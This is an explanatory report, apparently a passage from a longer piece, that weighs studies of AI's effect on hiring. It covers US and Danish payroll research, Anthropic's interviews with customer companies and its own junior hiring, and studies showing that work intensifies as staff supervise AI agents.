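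Employers may also be hiring fewer people of every kind. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in its *Class of 2026* (2026) that a low hiring rate is a major cause of young graduates' difficulties, and that high-tech industries have not had large job losses from AI. A general fall in hiring would hurt the young most, because they depend on it more. Suppose an industry hires 60 young people a year for every 100 it employs, and 20 older people for every 100. A 10% cut in all hiring would then mean six fewer young hires and two fewer older hires per 100 staff in each group. Meng and Chen's results fit this account, since exposed industries, compared with others, had no larger proportional fall in young people's hiring rate than in older people's.

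Exposed jobs also recruit more of their entrants straight from college, so a general slump would look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this on jobs that do not need a degree and on 18- to 21-year-olds, whose hiring rates are more alike in exposed and unexposed work. They found a similar divergence in both, so a general slump probably explains some but not all of the gap.

### The pandemic, education and remote work

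Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic boom, up to mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 of those 30 points to the boom unwinding, which had finished by November 2022. The fall continued for another three and a half years, which is good evidence that employers were not only correcting their pandemic hiring. It is weaker evidence against a slower change that began around 2020, and Tucker did find shifts in employment, hiring and separations at about that time.

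Brynjolfsson and colleagues find education harder to rule out as an explanation. When they compared only occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap for the most exposed young workers halved, from 18 points to 9. In a sample of firms starting in 2021, it fell from 19 to 6 and lost statistical significance. School closures may have left recent graduates less prepared, in which case employers would hire fewer of them with or without AI. But no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so there are few occupations with similar graduate shares to compare. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also argue that AI is best at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. They treat the estimates with and without this adjustment as a range. They also found the gap in occupations where fewer than 30%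 of workers have degrees, which poorly prepared graduates cannot explain.

Studies using different data disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements, and found that adjusting for remote work removed much of the link. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same calculation on ADP's records, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of juniors among new hires, and remote work added little. Nobody has yet explained why the two sources give different results.

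Evidence on actual AI use is also mixed. In the ADP data, employment of the most exposed young workers fell most, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most. In Denmark, however, the decline was not concentrated at workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI.

### 2001 and 2008

Meng and Chen also applied today's exposure ranking to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI. The table shows the change in employment from just before each episode to about three years later, in the 21 states with records for all three episodes. Young workers are aged 22 to 24 and older workers 35 to 44.

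| | 2001 recession and after | 2008–09 recession and after | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Young workers' relative loss in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

The last row compares the young with the older group and exposed industries with the rest, and the gap is almost the same each time. Young people lost ground in these industries after both recessions, so a gap of this size is not in itself a sign of AI.

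Older workers in exposed industries lost jobs after both earlier recessions, but since 2022 their numbers have held up or grown slightly. The recent gap is also unusual for a period without a recession. Across 30 such periods between 2004 and 2019, the same measure nearly always lay between an 8% loss and a 9% gain. But when Meng and Chen shuffled the exposure labels among industries within the same broad sector, about one shuffle in eight produced a gap as large as the real one. Some of what looks like exposure to AI may therefore be a feature of whole sectors such as finance or information.

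None of these sources records why an employer did not fill a post. Meng and Chen conclude that distinguishing a hiring freeze from a failure to replace leavers would require employers' own records of vacancies, accepted offers, replacement decisions and reasons for leaving, linked to evidence of AI use from before those decisions.

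## Danish workplaces: changed tasks, little change in pay or hours

Denmark can link AI use to employment records, though not to employers' reasons for leaving a post empty. Its tax authorities collect every employee's pay, hours and occupation each month, and Statistics Denmark can send a questionnaire to anyone's official digital mailbox. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) combined these records with survey answers to compare workers and workplaces that had taken up AI chatbots with those that had not. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found almost no difference in pay, hours, hiring or departures. This is the best evidence that counting only redundancies missed little, at least until the end of 2024.

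### Eleven occupations and 7,000 workplaces

Humlum and Vestergaard invited 115,000 workers to take a survey in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and about 25,000 gave complete answers each time. Most of the analysis uses the 2024 answers, which came from 7,000 workplaces. Everyone worked in one of eleven occupations with high exposure scores: accountants, customer support staff, financial advisers, HR professionals, IT support staff, journalists, legal professionals, marketing professionals, office clerks, software developers and teachers. Any effect of chatbots on employment in Denmark should have appeared in these jobs first.

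More than three-quarters of the people invited did not complete the survey, so AI enthusiasts could have dominated the sample. To check, Humlum and Vestergaard randomly varied the prize for taking part, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes drew more replies, but chatbot use was about the same at every prize level.

Hiring and firing costs in Denmark are about as low as in the United States, so an employer that needed fewer staff could have cut jobs.

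### Workplaces that encouraged chatbots

By late 2024, 43% of these workers had an employer that encouraged chatbot use at work, and only 6% had one that banned it. Encouragement greatly increased use, especially when the employer also bought a company chatbot and trained people.

| What the employer did | Staff who had used a chatbot at work | Staff who used one daily |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 41% | 7% |
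| Encouraged use | 76% | 18% |
| Encouraged use, bought a company chatbot and gave training | 93% | 28% |

Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. Similar firms often chose different policies. Within an occupation, a firm's age, size, productivity and ownership explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement. Encouragement is a weaker source of chance variation than GitHub's contract dates, because managers who encourage AI may differ from other managers in ways nobody recorded. But employment at the two groups of workplaces had followed similar paths before chatbots arrived.

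### Pay, hours and young staff

Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to. The gap was just as large before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots did not cause it. After allowing for earlier differences, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated an average effect on earnings and hours of about zero, and their confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. Earnings did not change even for people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. Among users, 97.7% said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

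Total hours worked at workplaces that encouraged AI use also stayed within 2% of the trend elsewhere. Hires, departures and the hours of existing staff did not diverge either. Estimates for single occupations are much less precise, so a moderate fall among, say, customer support staff could have gone undetected.

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in several of these occupations, including software development, marketing and legal work, much as it did in the United States. Their share of employment dropped by about 0.6 percentage points, from roughly 8%, between October 2022 and December 2024. But the share fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and the data rule out an extra fall there of more than 0.33 points. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged use, chatbots could explain at most 0.14 points of the overall fall (0.43 × 0.33), or less than a quarter.

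That calculation leaves out employers that stopped recruiting because of what they expected AI to do. If they did so whether or not they encouraged chatbot use, hiring would fall in both groups and the comparison would not detect the effect. Humlum and Vestergaard think such wider effects were small, partly because the eleven occupations' share of all hours worked in Denmark stayed steady at a fifth.

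Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users. By December 2024, they worked more in their newest occupation than non-users did, by about 4% of a full-time job. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but there were too few of these users to raise average earnings. Chatbots may have helped them into better jobs, or people new to a job may find chatbots more useful.

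An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), ruled out effects larger than 1%, a limit people still quote. Its employment records ended in June 2024. The current version adds six months of records, raises the limit to 2%, and puts much more weight on how jobs changed inside workplaces.

### A fall in hiring at small Danish firms

More recent records are less reassuring. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) of Denmark's central bank studied firms that first reported using AI in 2023, in an official technology survey. They extended each firm's 2021–2022 employment trend, measured how far the firm later fell short of it, and compared adopters' shortfalls with those of firms in the same industry that reported no AI use.

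Employment at adopters was 6% below trend after two years, relative to non-adopters, and 11% below by late 2025. The whole gap came from adopters with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff, which ended up about 15% below their trend. For a firm that would otherwise have had 50 people, that means seven or eight fewer posts. The firms shrank by hiring less, while departures and wages barely changed, so a redundancy count would have missed nearly all of the effect. Employment in AI-exposed occupations was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations.

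Both Danish studies could be right. Humlum and Vestergaard's records stop in December 2024, when the gap the central bank found was about half its later size. Their comparison group had also used AI to some extent, since 41% of staff had tried a chatbot even where the employer did nothing to promote it, so the comparison will show a smaller effect than one with people who had not used AI at all. An effect found only in small firms is also easy to miss in a sample that includes many people at large ones.

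The central bank's estimate also has a weakness. If early adopters boomed more than other firms in 2021 and 2022, as the early buyers of Copilot did, they would have fallen further below their trend lines even without AI. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, because a firm's AI use and its staffing plans may come from the same strategy. Their estimate has changed too; their June slides, *Prompting Change* (2026), put the fall over two years at about 8%.

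Repeating the exercise with the same firms' annual accounts gave a range of possible effects from an 8% fall to a 5% rise, so anyone with only yearly figures would have reported no effect.

Denmark's total employment shows no clear effect from AI. In Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the central bank, suggests that people who might have joined the adopting firms found work elsewhere. Across the euro area, a European Central Bank survey found no significant difference in job creation or losses between firms that use AI and those that do not (Cyprus Mail, *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds*, 2026). Firms that used AI heavily were about 4% more likely to hire, but this may be because growing firms are more willing to buy AI.

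### Time saved and tasks added

The chatbot users in Humlum and Vestergaard's study saved about 3% of their working hours on average, or just over an hour in a 37-hour week. This estimate combines how often people used chatbots with how much time they said they saved on those days. The study counted a reported saving of 15 to 60 minutes as 37.5 minutes. With an eight-hour day, that is about 8% of working time for a daily user and 1.6% for someone who used a chatbot once a week. Savings ranged from 0.7% among teachers to 6.1% among marketing professionals. People may overestimate what they save, so the true figures could be lower.

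Most chatbot users (85%) said they put saved time into other tasks at work, some of them new. About 17% of users whose employers had promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks because of them, compared with about 8% of users whose employers had not.

About two-fifths of the new AI-related tasks involved producing something with a chatbot, such as marketing copy. Around a third involved checking what AI had produced or policing its use, and a quarter involved fitting AI into the way people worked. Lawyers wrote their organisations' rules on AI, and software developers tuned coding assistants to particular projects. Many teachers had to detect homework that pupils had written with AI. Some people who did not use chatbots also had new tasks, including 10% of the teachers who had never used one.

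Some of the saved time went on work that existed only because of AI, a small-scale version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect. This helps explain why the time saved did not lead to fewer hours or staff. It also means that the 3% time saving overstates how much labour an employer could have spared.

### Different tasks in the same job advertisement

Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used US job advertisements to study changing tasks. They sampled 9.4 million of the 188 million advertisements that the data firm Lightcast collected between January 2021 and June 2025. A language model listed the tasks in each one and judged whether AI could greatly speed them up without loss of quality. These judgements gave each advertisement its own exposure score, so an occupation's score could change as employers rewrote the job.

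Suppose an insurer advertises 50 jobs for claims handlers, in which AI could speed up 60% of the tasks, and 50 for site inspectors, in which it could speed up 20%. The average is 40%. A year later the insurer advertises 40 handler jobs and 60 inspector jobs, and has rewritten both so that the share of tasks AI could speed up is 3 percentage points lower in each. The average is now 33%. The change in the mix of jobs accounts for 4 of the 7 points, and rewriting the jobs accounts for the other 3.

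Wang and colleagues did this calculation for combinations of occupation, industry and seniority across the whole country. From the third quarter of 2023, the changing mix of jobs accounted for 52% of the fall in average exposure. Changed tasks within the same occupation, industry and seniority accounted for 39.5%, and the two happening together accounted for the rest. For senior jobs, the changing mix accounted for 71% of the fall, while for junior jobs the fall was split more evenly among these sources. A junior applicant may therefore find fewer advertisements for some jobs and different tasks in the ones that remain.

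Counting vacancies by occupation would miss the rewritten jobs. But Wang and colleagues do not show that AI caused the rewriting. Average exposure stopped rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and partly recovered after 2023. The slump in technology hiring could explain much of the changing mix of vacancies. Employers also rewrite advertisements for many reasons, and the job advertised may differ from the work the recruit ends up doing.

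### A steady mix of occupations in the United States

Researchers at the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, looked for signs of AI disrupting the US labour market by measuring how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They report in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady. The share of unemployed people coming from exposed jobs was not rising either. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it did after computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

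The researchers compare their method to a fire alarm that might miss a small fire on the stove but "would clearly detect if the house was burning down". The method would also miss an evenly spread fall in employment, because the occupational mix would not change if every occupation shrank by 2%. Exposure scores add further uncertainty, as the Budget Lab found little correlation between an occupation's exposure and how much its tasks featured in people's use of Claude.

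### What 0.39 and 0.36 mean

Whether a null result, meaning a finding of no detectable effect, is reassuring depends on how large an effect to expect. In the surveys that Meng and Chen use, employed US adults spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and said it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. If employers had turned every saved hour into job cuts, employment would have fallen by at most that share, or 2.2 to 3.5 million of roughly 160 million employees. Even the higher figure is about the number of people who quit in a single month, so employers could have made the whole cut through attrition.

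Meng and Chen asked whether the null results rule out the extreme case in which employers turn all the time saved by AI into job cuts. Their benchmark is 0.36, meaning that workers report saving 36 hours for every 100 hours they spend using AI. In an occupation where people use AI for 10% of their hours, such cuts would reduce employment by about 3.6%.

The 0.39 is the largest fall in employment per unit of time spent using AI that is consistent with the US data. To find it, Meng and Chen repeated a Budget Lab comparison of more and less exposed occupations using data from the monthly household survey. They took the most pessimistic end of the confidence interval and adjusted it for how much more the exposed occupations use AI. In the occupation where people use AI for 10% of their hours, employment could therefore have fallen by up to 3.9%. That is more than the 3.6% fall that would result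 if employers turned all the saved time into fewer jobs, so the null result cannot rule this out. The data are also consistent with no job losses at all.

The margin is thin and depends on Meng and Chen's assumption that AI use rises in proportion to observed exposure, since nobody has measured AI use accurately in each occupation. If the gap in AI use between the two groups were more than 10% wider than they assume, the data would rule out the extreme case. A second comparison leaves more room, with a limit of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35. Meng and Chen also acknowledge that they chose some of their methods after seeing the results. Their calculation is good evidence that the US null results are weak, but no evidence that job cuts on this scale happened.

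The same reasoning applies to Denmark, where employers' encouragement raised the share of staff who had used chatbots by about 35 percentage points. The average user saved 3% of their hours, so workplaces that encouraged chatbot use saved roughly an extra 1% of total hours compared with the others. If they had cut staff to match, total hours would have fallen by about 1%, which is within the 2% fall that Humlum and Vestergaard could not rule out.

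Meng and Chen calculate that if all the job losses had fallen on 22- to 25-year-olds, the largest loss the Danish data allow would equal about 35% of the time saved. Danish employers therefore did not turn all of the time saved into fewer junior jobs, provided that people who used chatbots because of encouragement saved as much time as the average user.

National averages also hide how unevenly AI's time savings are spread across workers. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 55% of workers did not use AI regularly. The 9% who said it saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. A team with ten such people would save at least 80 hours a week, equal to two full-time posts. A company with several teams like that could cut its hiring noticeably while the national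 figures hardly changed.

### Using a null result inside one organisation

Employment varies between workplaces by far more than the average effect of AI. In Humlum and Vestergaard's data, it was not unusual for a workplace to end 2024 with employment 40% lower or 75% higher than its occupation and staff profile would predict. The Danish average therefore cannot show whether an employer that is 9% short of its hiring plan, like the invented firm with 90 missing posts, replaced recruits with AI or had an ordinary bad year.

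It is more useful for judging large claims. If a manager said that a general-purpose chatbot had cut the need for staff by 10% in 2024, that result would have been far from typical, even in the most exposed occupations. An employer should want to see which tasks staff no longer did, and who was checking the AI's work, before cutting its staffing budget. A small firm has less reason to doubt the claim, given the central bank's results.

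Most of the Danish null result concerns chatbots that helped people with their work up to 2024. Bonin and colleagues report that the share of surveyed Danish firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, and Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) gives a figure of 59%. According to the Budget Lab's account of Anthropic's data, 77% of tasks were automation among businesses that build Claude into their own software, while about half of chatbot use helped people do the work themselves. The result from Danish offices that encouraged staff to try ChatGPT is therefore a poor guide for an employer that is automating whole processes in 2026.

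Work can change even when headcount stays steady. Payroll records don't show, for example, that a teacher now spends time checking whether pupils wrote their own homework. Humlum and Vestergaard learned this by asking teachers, and employers can ask their own staff how their tasks have changed.

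## How 58 companies that use Claude describe their hiring

Managers can explain why they left a post empty, which payroll records don't show. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews with employees and managers at 58 US companies that use its Claude models. About two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI. Only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated it.

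The companies included AI start-ups, century-old firms, hedge funds, law firms and trucking companies. According to *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026), the researchers chose them for variety and did not try to make them representative. The two-thirds figure therefore describes customers who had already decided that Claude was worth using, and it is not an estimate for American employers in general. It is also a share of companies, so a firm that decided against one hire counts as much as a firm that decided against a hundred. With 66 interviews across 58 companies, at least 50 companies were interviewed only once, so the evidence on their hiring comes from a single conversation with their AI supplier.

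### Growth without the extra staff

Interviewees mostly talked about getting more done. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), breaks down the uses of AI in which interviewees described a clear gain. In 55% of these, the company produced more or better work, and in 19% it cut costs. Only 7% benefited employees directly, mostly by removing tedious tasks. A company that uses AI to produce more has little reason to dismiss people, but it may need fewer recruits as it grows.

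Most of the reduction in hiring happened this way, according to Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026). About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. Some companies also dropped contractors.

| What the company did | Companies | Effect on its own headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Grew without the extra staff it once expected to need | Most of the roughly 39 that hired less | Flat or rising |
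| Did not replace leavers | About a third of those | Falls |
| Dropped contractors | 9 | None |
| Eliminated a job and dismissed the person | 2 | Falls |

A redundancy count would include only the last row. The Senate bill on AI-related job losses would also count the second row, because it covers an empty post if someone recently held it. It would still miss the first row, where most of the change happened.

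Five more companies dismissed employees who firmly resisted using AI. The jobs still existed, so these dismissals were not redundancies either, but the employees lost their work because of AI, just as those at the other two companies did. The official US layoff series would include these dismissals but not link them to AI.

Ten companies said AI had led them to hire more people, mainly to introduce the tools. SIEPR cites a larger study in which employment at firms that adopted AI for business use grew by 10% over the next two years. The growth was concentrated among the firms that spent most on AI per employee, but that may be because expanding firms spend more on everything, as the early buyers of Copilot probably did.

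Some of the new jobs are at the companies that sell AI. The research group Epoch AI examined job openings at leading AI developers and found that sales and related roles had grown from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings in about a year. The growth was strongest in technical jobs helping customers put AI to use. A study of the customers alone would leave these jobs out.

### A 90% cut in recruits

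One company gave its document reviewers an AI agent that checks documents against the company's approval rules. Neely writes that the company then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. 虎嗅网 gives a fuller account, in which management hoped to make that cut the following year, once each reviewer was handling twice as many documents. Management had trouble persuading reviewers to accept double the workload. Some finished a review in two minutes while others still took more than ten, and managers were considering gift cards as an incentive.

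A company could cut its hiring by 90% even if AI took over far less than 90% of the work. Suppose it has 100 reviewers and expects 10 to leave next year and the number of documents to rise by 20%. It plans to hire 30 people, bringing the team to 120. If AI lets each reviewer handle 30% more documents, about 92 reviewers can do the work of 120. With 90 remaining after the departures, the company needs two or three recruits instead of 30. If output per reviewer really doubled, it would need only 60 people, and 30 of the remaining 90 would have too little to do.

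If the reviewers don't speed up, the company will have to restore the hires or let documents pile up. According to 虎嗅网's account, this is an anticipatory cut, and a researcher looking only at the hiring plan could not tell it from one that followed a real gain.

Another company decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to write their own SQL queries to get information from databases. If the company had never advertised those analyst jobs, the only record of the decision would have been the memory of the people who made it. Neely objects that junior analysts learn what to question in the results by writing queries and defending them. A law firm in the study had the same problem when AI began drafting some of its documents, so it had junior and senior lawyers review the AI's drafts together. Junior lawyers there still get some training, though reviewing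 a draft may teach them less than writing one.

### Contractors overseas

The nine companies that cut back on contractors had used them for work such as software development, customer service and legal services, much of it overseas. One financial company dropped more than 100 offshore contractors who worked on data and software. An executive at another company ended its contract with an overseas design firm because AI was faster, better and cheaper.

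Anthropic's finding of few layoffs covers only the companies' own US employees. One customer also ended the work of over 100 contractors, who may well outnumber everyone dismissed from an eliminated job in the whole study. It did not have to make anyone redundant, because the contractors were not on its staff. Because they worked outside the United States, American payroll data, layoff surveys and WARN notices could not have included them even if they had lost their jobs. Some may have kept their jobs, if the supplier that employed them found another client.

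Companies are likely to cut contractors first, because they can let a contract expire without paying severance or upsetting their own staff. Contractor cuts can therefore be an early sign of change, and Faisal reports that the researchers see them as a possible warning for the international business services industry. The cuts are also a reason to be cautious about the low number of layoffs. If these companies have been protecting employees by cutting contractors, they can do so only while they have contractors left to cut.

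Firms also drop contractors first when money is short, as they did long before AI. The design firm is a convincing case because the executive said AI now did the same work. The case of the 100 data and software contractors is less clear because companies were already spending less on software development for other reasons.

### What a manager can and can't know

The interviews are most persuasive where a manager describes a particular piece of work and who used to do it. An engineering head at a health management company said that buying more AI use had added so much capacity that the company needed to hire fewer people. That establishes the manager's reason, which matters because two companies with identical hiring records may have left posts empty for different reasons.

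The reason a manager gives for hiring less may still be wrong, because managers, like researchers, cannot see how many people they would have hired without AI. A manager whose budget was tight the year AI tools arrived may sincerely credit the tools. Efficiency is also a more attractive explanation than weak demand. Neely reports that the finance chief of ServiceNow, a software company, told investors that greater efficiency let it recruit less.

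The start-ups show how large the error could be. Six of them estimated how many people they would need without AI, and the average answer was four times their present staff. On that estimate, a start-up with 20 employees would need 80. The difference of 60 probably overstates the number of missing jobs, because the start-up would not have done some of the work without AI. In an earlier study, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of their AI-assisted work would not have been done without AI. If the same were true of everything the start-up does, it would have needed about 58 people, and the number of missing jobs would fall to 38. It would fall further if the start-up could not have afforded 58 salaries, and most young companies with 20 employees could not. The fourfold figure therefore reflects how much the start-ups produce, and is a poor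 measure of how many people they would have hired without AI.

The estimates of saved time are also uncertain. The 2025 study acknowledged that people may misjudge how much AI helps them, and cited an experiment by the research organisation METR in which experienced programmers overestimated the benefit.

Managers may also not know how much time AI is saving. One executive discovered that employees were hiding the ten hours a week it saved them so that they could walk their dogs. A private equity manager suspected that some people at the companies he invested in were working half days. At such companies AI has reduced the labour needed, but the saving has gone to employees and has not yet affected hiring. Interviews can uncover this if the staff trust the interviewer. Employees had good reasons for secrecy. Companies often need experts to write the instructions for AI that may replace them,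 and one employee compared taking part to building their own coffin.

### Anthropic's own recruits

Five weeks before the customer study, the same economists and a colleague published a study of their employer, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). They had access to the company's hiring records as well as its managers, so they could compare what managers said with what the company did. An article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, describes the evidence as employment records, data on AI use, staff surveys, hiring scorecards and 17 long interviews.

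Juniors made up 27% of the people Anthropic hired into technical jobs at the beginning of 2025 and 9% in 2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Over the past year, though, the company tripled in size. *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构* (2026), on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), adds that technical staff fell from 61% of the workforce to 56%. Those percentages give the following numbers for an invented company that grows from 1,000 people to 3,000.

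| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Technical staff | 610 | 1,680 |
| Junior technical staff | 128 | 235 |

Every number rises, including the number of junior staff, which grows by more than 80%. The change appears only in the mix of new recruits, so counting job losses or comparing headcounts would miss it.

The mix also has a weakness, because the junior share can fall without any fall in the number of junior recruits. A company that hires 100 technical people, 27% of them junior, takes on 27 juniors. If it hires 300 the next year, 9% of them junior, it again takes on 27, though it would have taken on 81 at the old share. The records suggest that the number of junior recruits fell as well as the share, since Anthropic published markedly fewer junior job advertisements after December 2025.

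The timing fits what managers said. According to 华尔街见闻, core technical teams that were already handing routine coding and bug fixing to Claude began discussing in January 2026 whether the company needed juniors. Someone familiar with performance engineering, the work of making software run faster, said the team's needs had changed almost overnight. By April, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. The number of junior staff also grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude for more complex work.

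Most of the managers did not say they had cut hiring because of AI, even though the junior share fell by two-thirds. They may have hired as many people as before but chosen more experienced ones. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark describes this kind of choice in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, saying that the company hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Researchers once needed large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work. A shortage of human attention could also lead companies to favour experienced people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents waiting for a person's input caused 80% of the delays in Claude sessions.

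Some of the shift may be unrelated to Claude's abilities. A company that has become rich and famous can attract senior people who would not have applied two years earlier, and it may want more of them to manage its growth. Anthropic offers two explanations for the smaller share of technical staff, which are that business departments naturally expand as a company grows and that Claude lets people in those departments write their own software. It did not separate the two effects. Its clerical staff stayed small partly because of AI assistants and automated checks, and partly because it outsourced the handling of service requests. The outsourced work has moved to another company's payroll, whether or not AI ends up doing it.

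### A seller studying its customers and itself

Outside researchers were sceptical of the October study. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) summarises their comments to the Guardian. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said the study came from "a company that wants to sell shares", and pointed out that no outside auditor had assessed it. The Guardian reported that Anthropic might list on the stock market as soon as November, and some AI researchers saw the study as an attempt to raise the company's valuation. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "shortsighted" to give software work to AI while hiring fewer beginners.

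Baker criticises the hiring policy but does not cast doubt on the figures. Posada questions at least the claim that AI was responsible. Prospective investors would like to hear that Anthropic's own product lets it grow with fewer beginners, so the company has good reason to prefer that explanation to an ordinary change in recruitment. The hiring percentages would be hard to fake for long, because an auditor could check them against personnel files and outsiders could check them roughly against employees' online profiles.

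Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University, discussing the wider labour market, mentioned pandemic over-hiring and AI-washing as possible causes other than AI. In a paper now in peer review, he found that conditions in AI-exposed occupations had worsened before ChatGPT's release. Neither cause fits Anthropic well, because its junior hiring fell in 2026 while the company was growing rapidly. They are harder to dismiss for its customers, many of which went through the same hiring boom and slump as everyone else.

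Posada's objection applies even more strongly to the customer study, which appeared a month after the critics spoke. The interviews were anonymous, so nobody outside Anthropic can ask the financial company whether it would have dropped its contractors anyway. The sample did not include companies that tried Claude and gave it up. The main result also suits Anthropic as a seller, because it implies that prospective customers can save on recruitment without the bad publicity of layoffs.

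Anthropic published some answers that do not help it sell Claude. One executive called a mediocre engineer with AI a public menace, and a law firm's operations director abandoned a plan to build recruitment software with AI because maintaining it would cost more than subscribing to a finished product. The ten companies that hired more also contradict the simplest sales pitch. The researchers therefore probably did not pick only convenient answers, but including these answers does not correct for managers' own mistakes.

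Peter McCrory, a co-author of both studies, still saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market in July, when he had newer data, and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year (Fortune, 2026). This is compatible with two-thirds of Anthropic's customers saying they are hiring less, since a company can truthfully say that after leaving a handful of posts empty.

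## Work intensity: the same staff doing more

When a company leaves posts empty and still gets the work done, AI may be doing the missing people's share, or the remaining staff may be working harder. Payroll records and output per head look the same either way. To tell the two apart, researchers have watched people at work, analysed calendars and software logs, and collected diaries.

### Eight months at a 200-person company

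The best-known study is by Aruna Ranganathan, a management professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student there. They described it in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they studied a US technology company of about 200 people from April to December 2025, observing staff on site two days a week and interviewing about 40 of them. ITPro's *AI isn't making work easier, it's intensifying it* reports that the company offered everyone AI subscriptions but did not make anyone use them.

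In an interview with Laura Counts for the university, Ye described three changes. People took on work that someone else would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts to AI during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so work filled what used to be breaks. They also worked on several tasks at once, for example by leaving an AI tool running during a meeting.

Most of this extra activity was voluntary. Ranganathan and Ye wrote that it "rarely felt like doing more work" (quoted in Information Age's *AI is making us work harder not better*). People enjoyed the momentum while using the tools, but some felt busier and less able to switch off when they looked back over a longer period. Ye's main worry is that employers get used to the higher output, so that voluntary effort becomes the expected standard and people have to do still more to stand out.

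The study is good evidence of how work can intensify but weak evidence of how often it does, because it covers one technology company and doesn't compare it with a similar company without AI. The research is also still in progress.

### Waiting agents and unread output

Wilmers and colleagues, who also examined Anthropic's hiring, found that by August 2026 AI agents under the direct supervision of the company's employees were working six hours for every hour the employees worked.

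Most delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person, but that does not show that people were overworked. An employee who sets an agent going at five o'clock and looks at the result the next morning leaves it waiting all night without doing any extra work. Hochstein (2026) says in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that Wilmers and colleagues do not discuss whether idle agents matter to the business. Interruptions from agents are a better sign of strain. One engineer compared the agents to children who report an unopened juice box as urgently as a cut finger.

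Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. They assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token, the unit of text a model produces. Hochstein gives the results by department, shown here against a 40-hour week.

| Department | Hours to read a week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
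| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The engineers' figure is equivalent to about 6.4 million words a week, more than anyone could read even in all 168 hours. Engineers don't read it all, and probably don't need to, since much of what an agent writes is a record of its intermediate steps. The table therefore gives the time complete checking would take, which is far more than people actually spend checking.

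Employees have responded by building tools to manage the agents. They write standing instructions, set up dashboards and have one agent review another's work. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work". Its share of interactive Claude sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. In the infrastructure group it reached 29%. These are shares of sessions, so they do not measure how much of the working week meta-work takes.

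Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Some of that comes from the company's rapid growth, since larger companies need more coordination. But meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who manage nobody. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that engineers now spend more of their time on strategy, which requires discussion. People may also have chosen to spend some of the time they saved in meetings. One employee whose routine work Claude had automated used the time to see 30% more clients.

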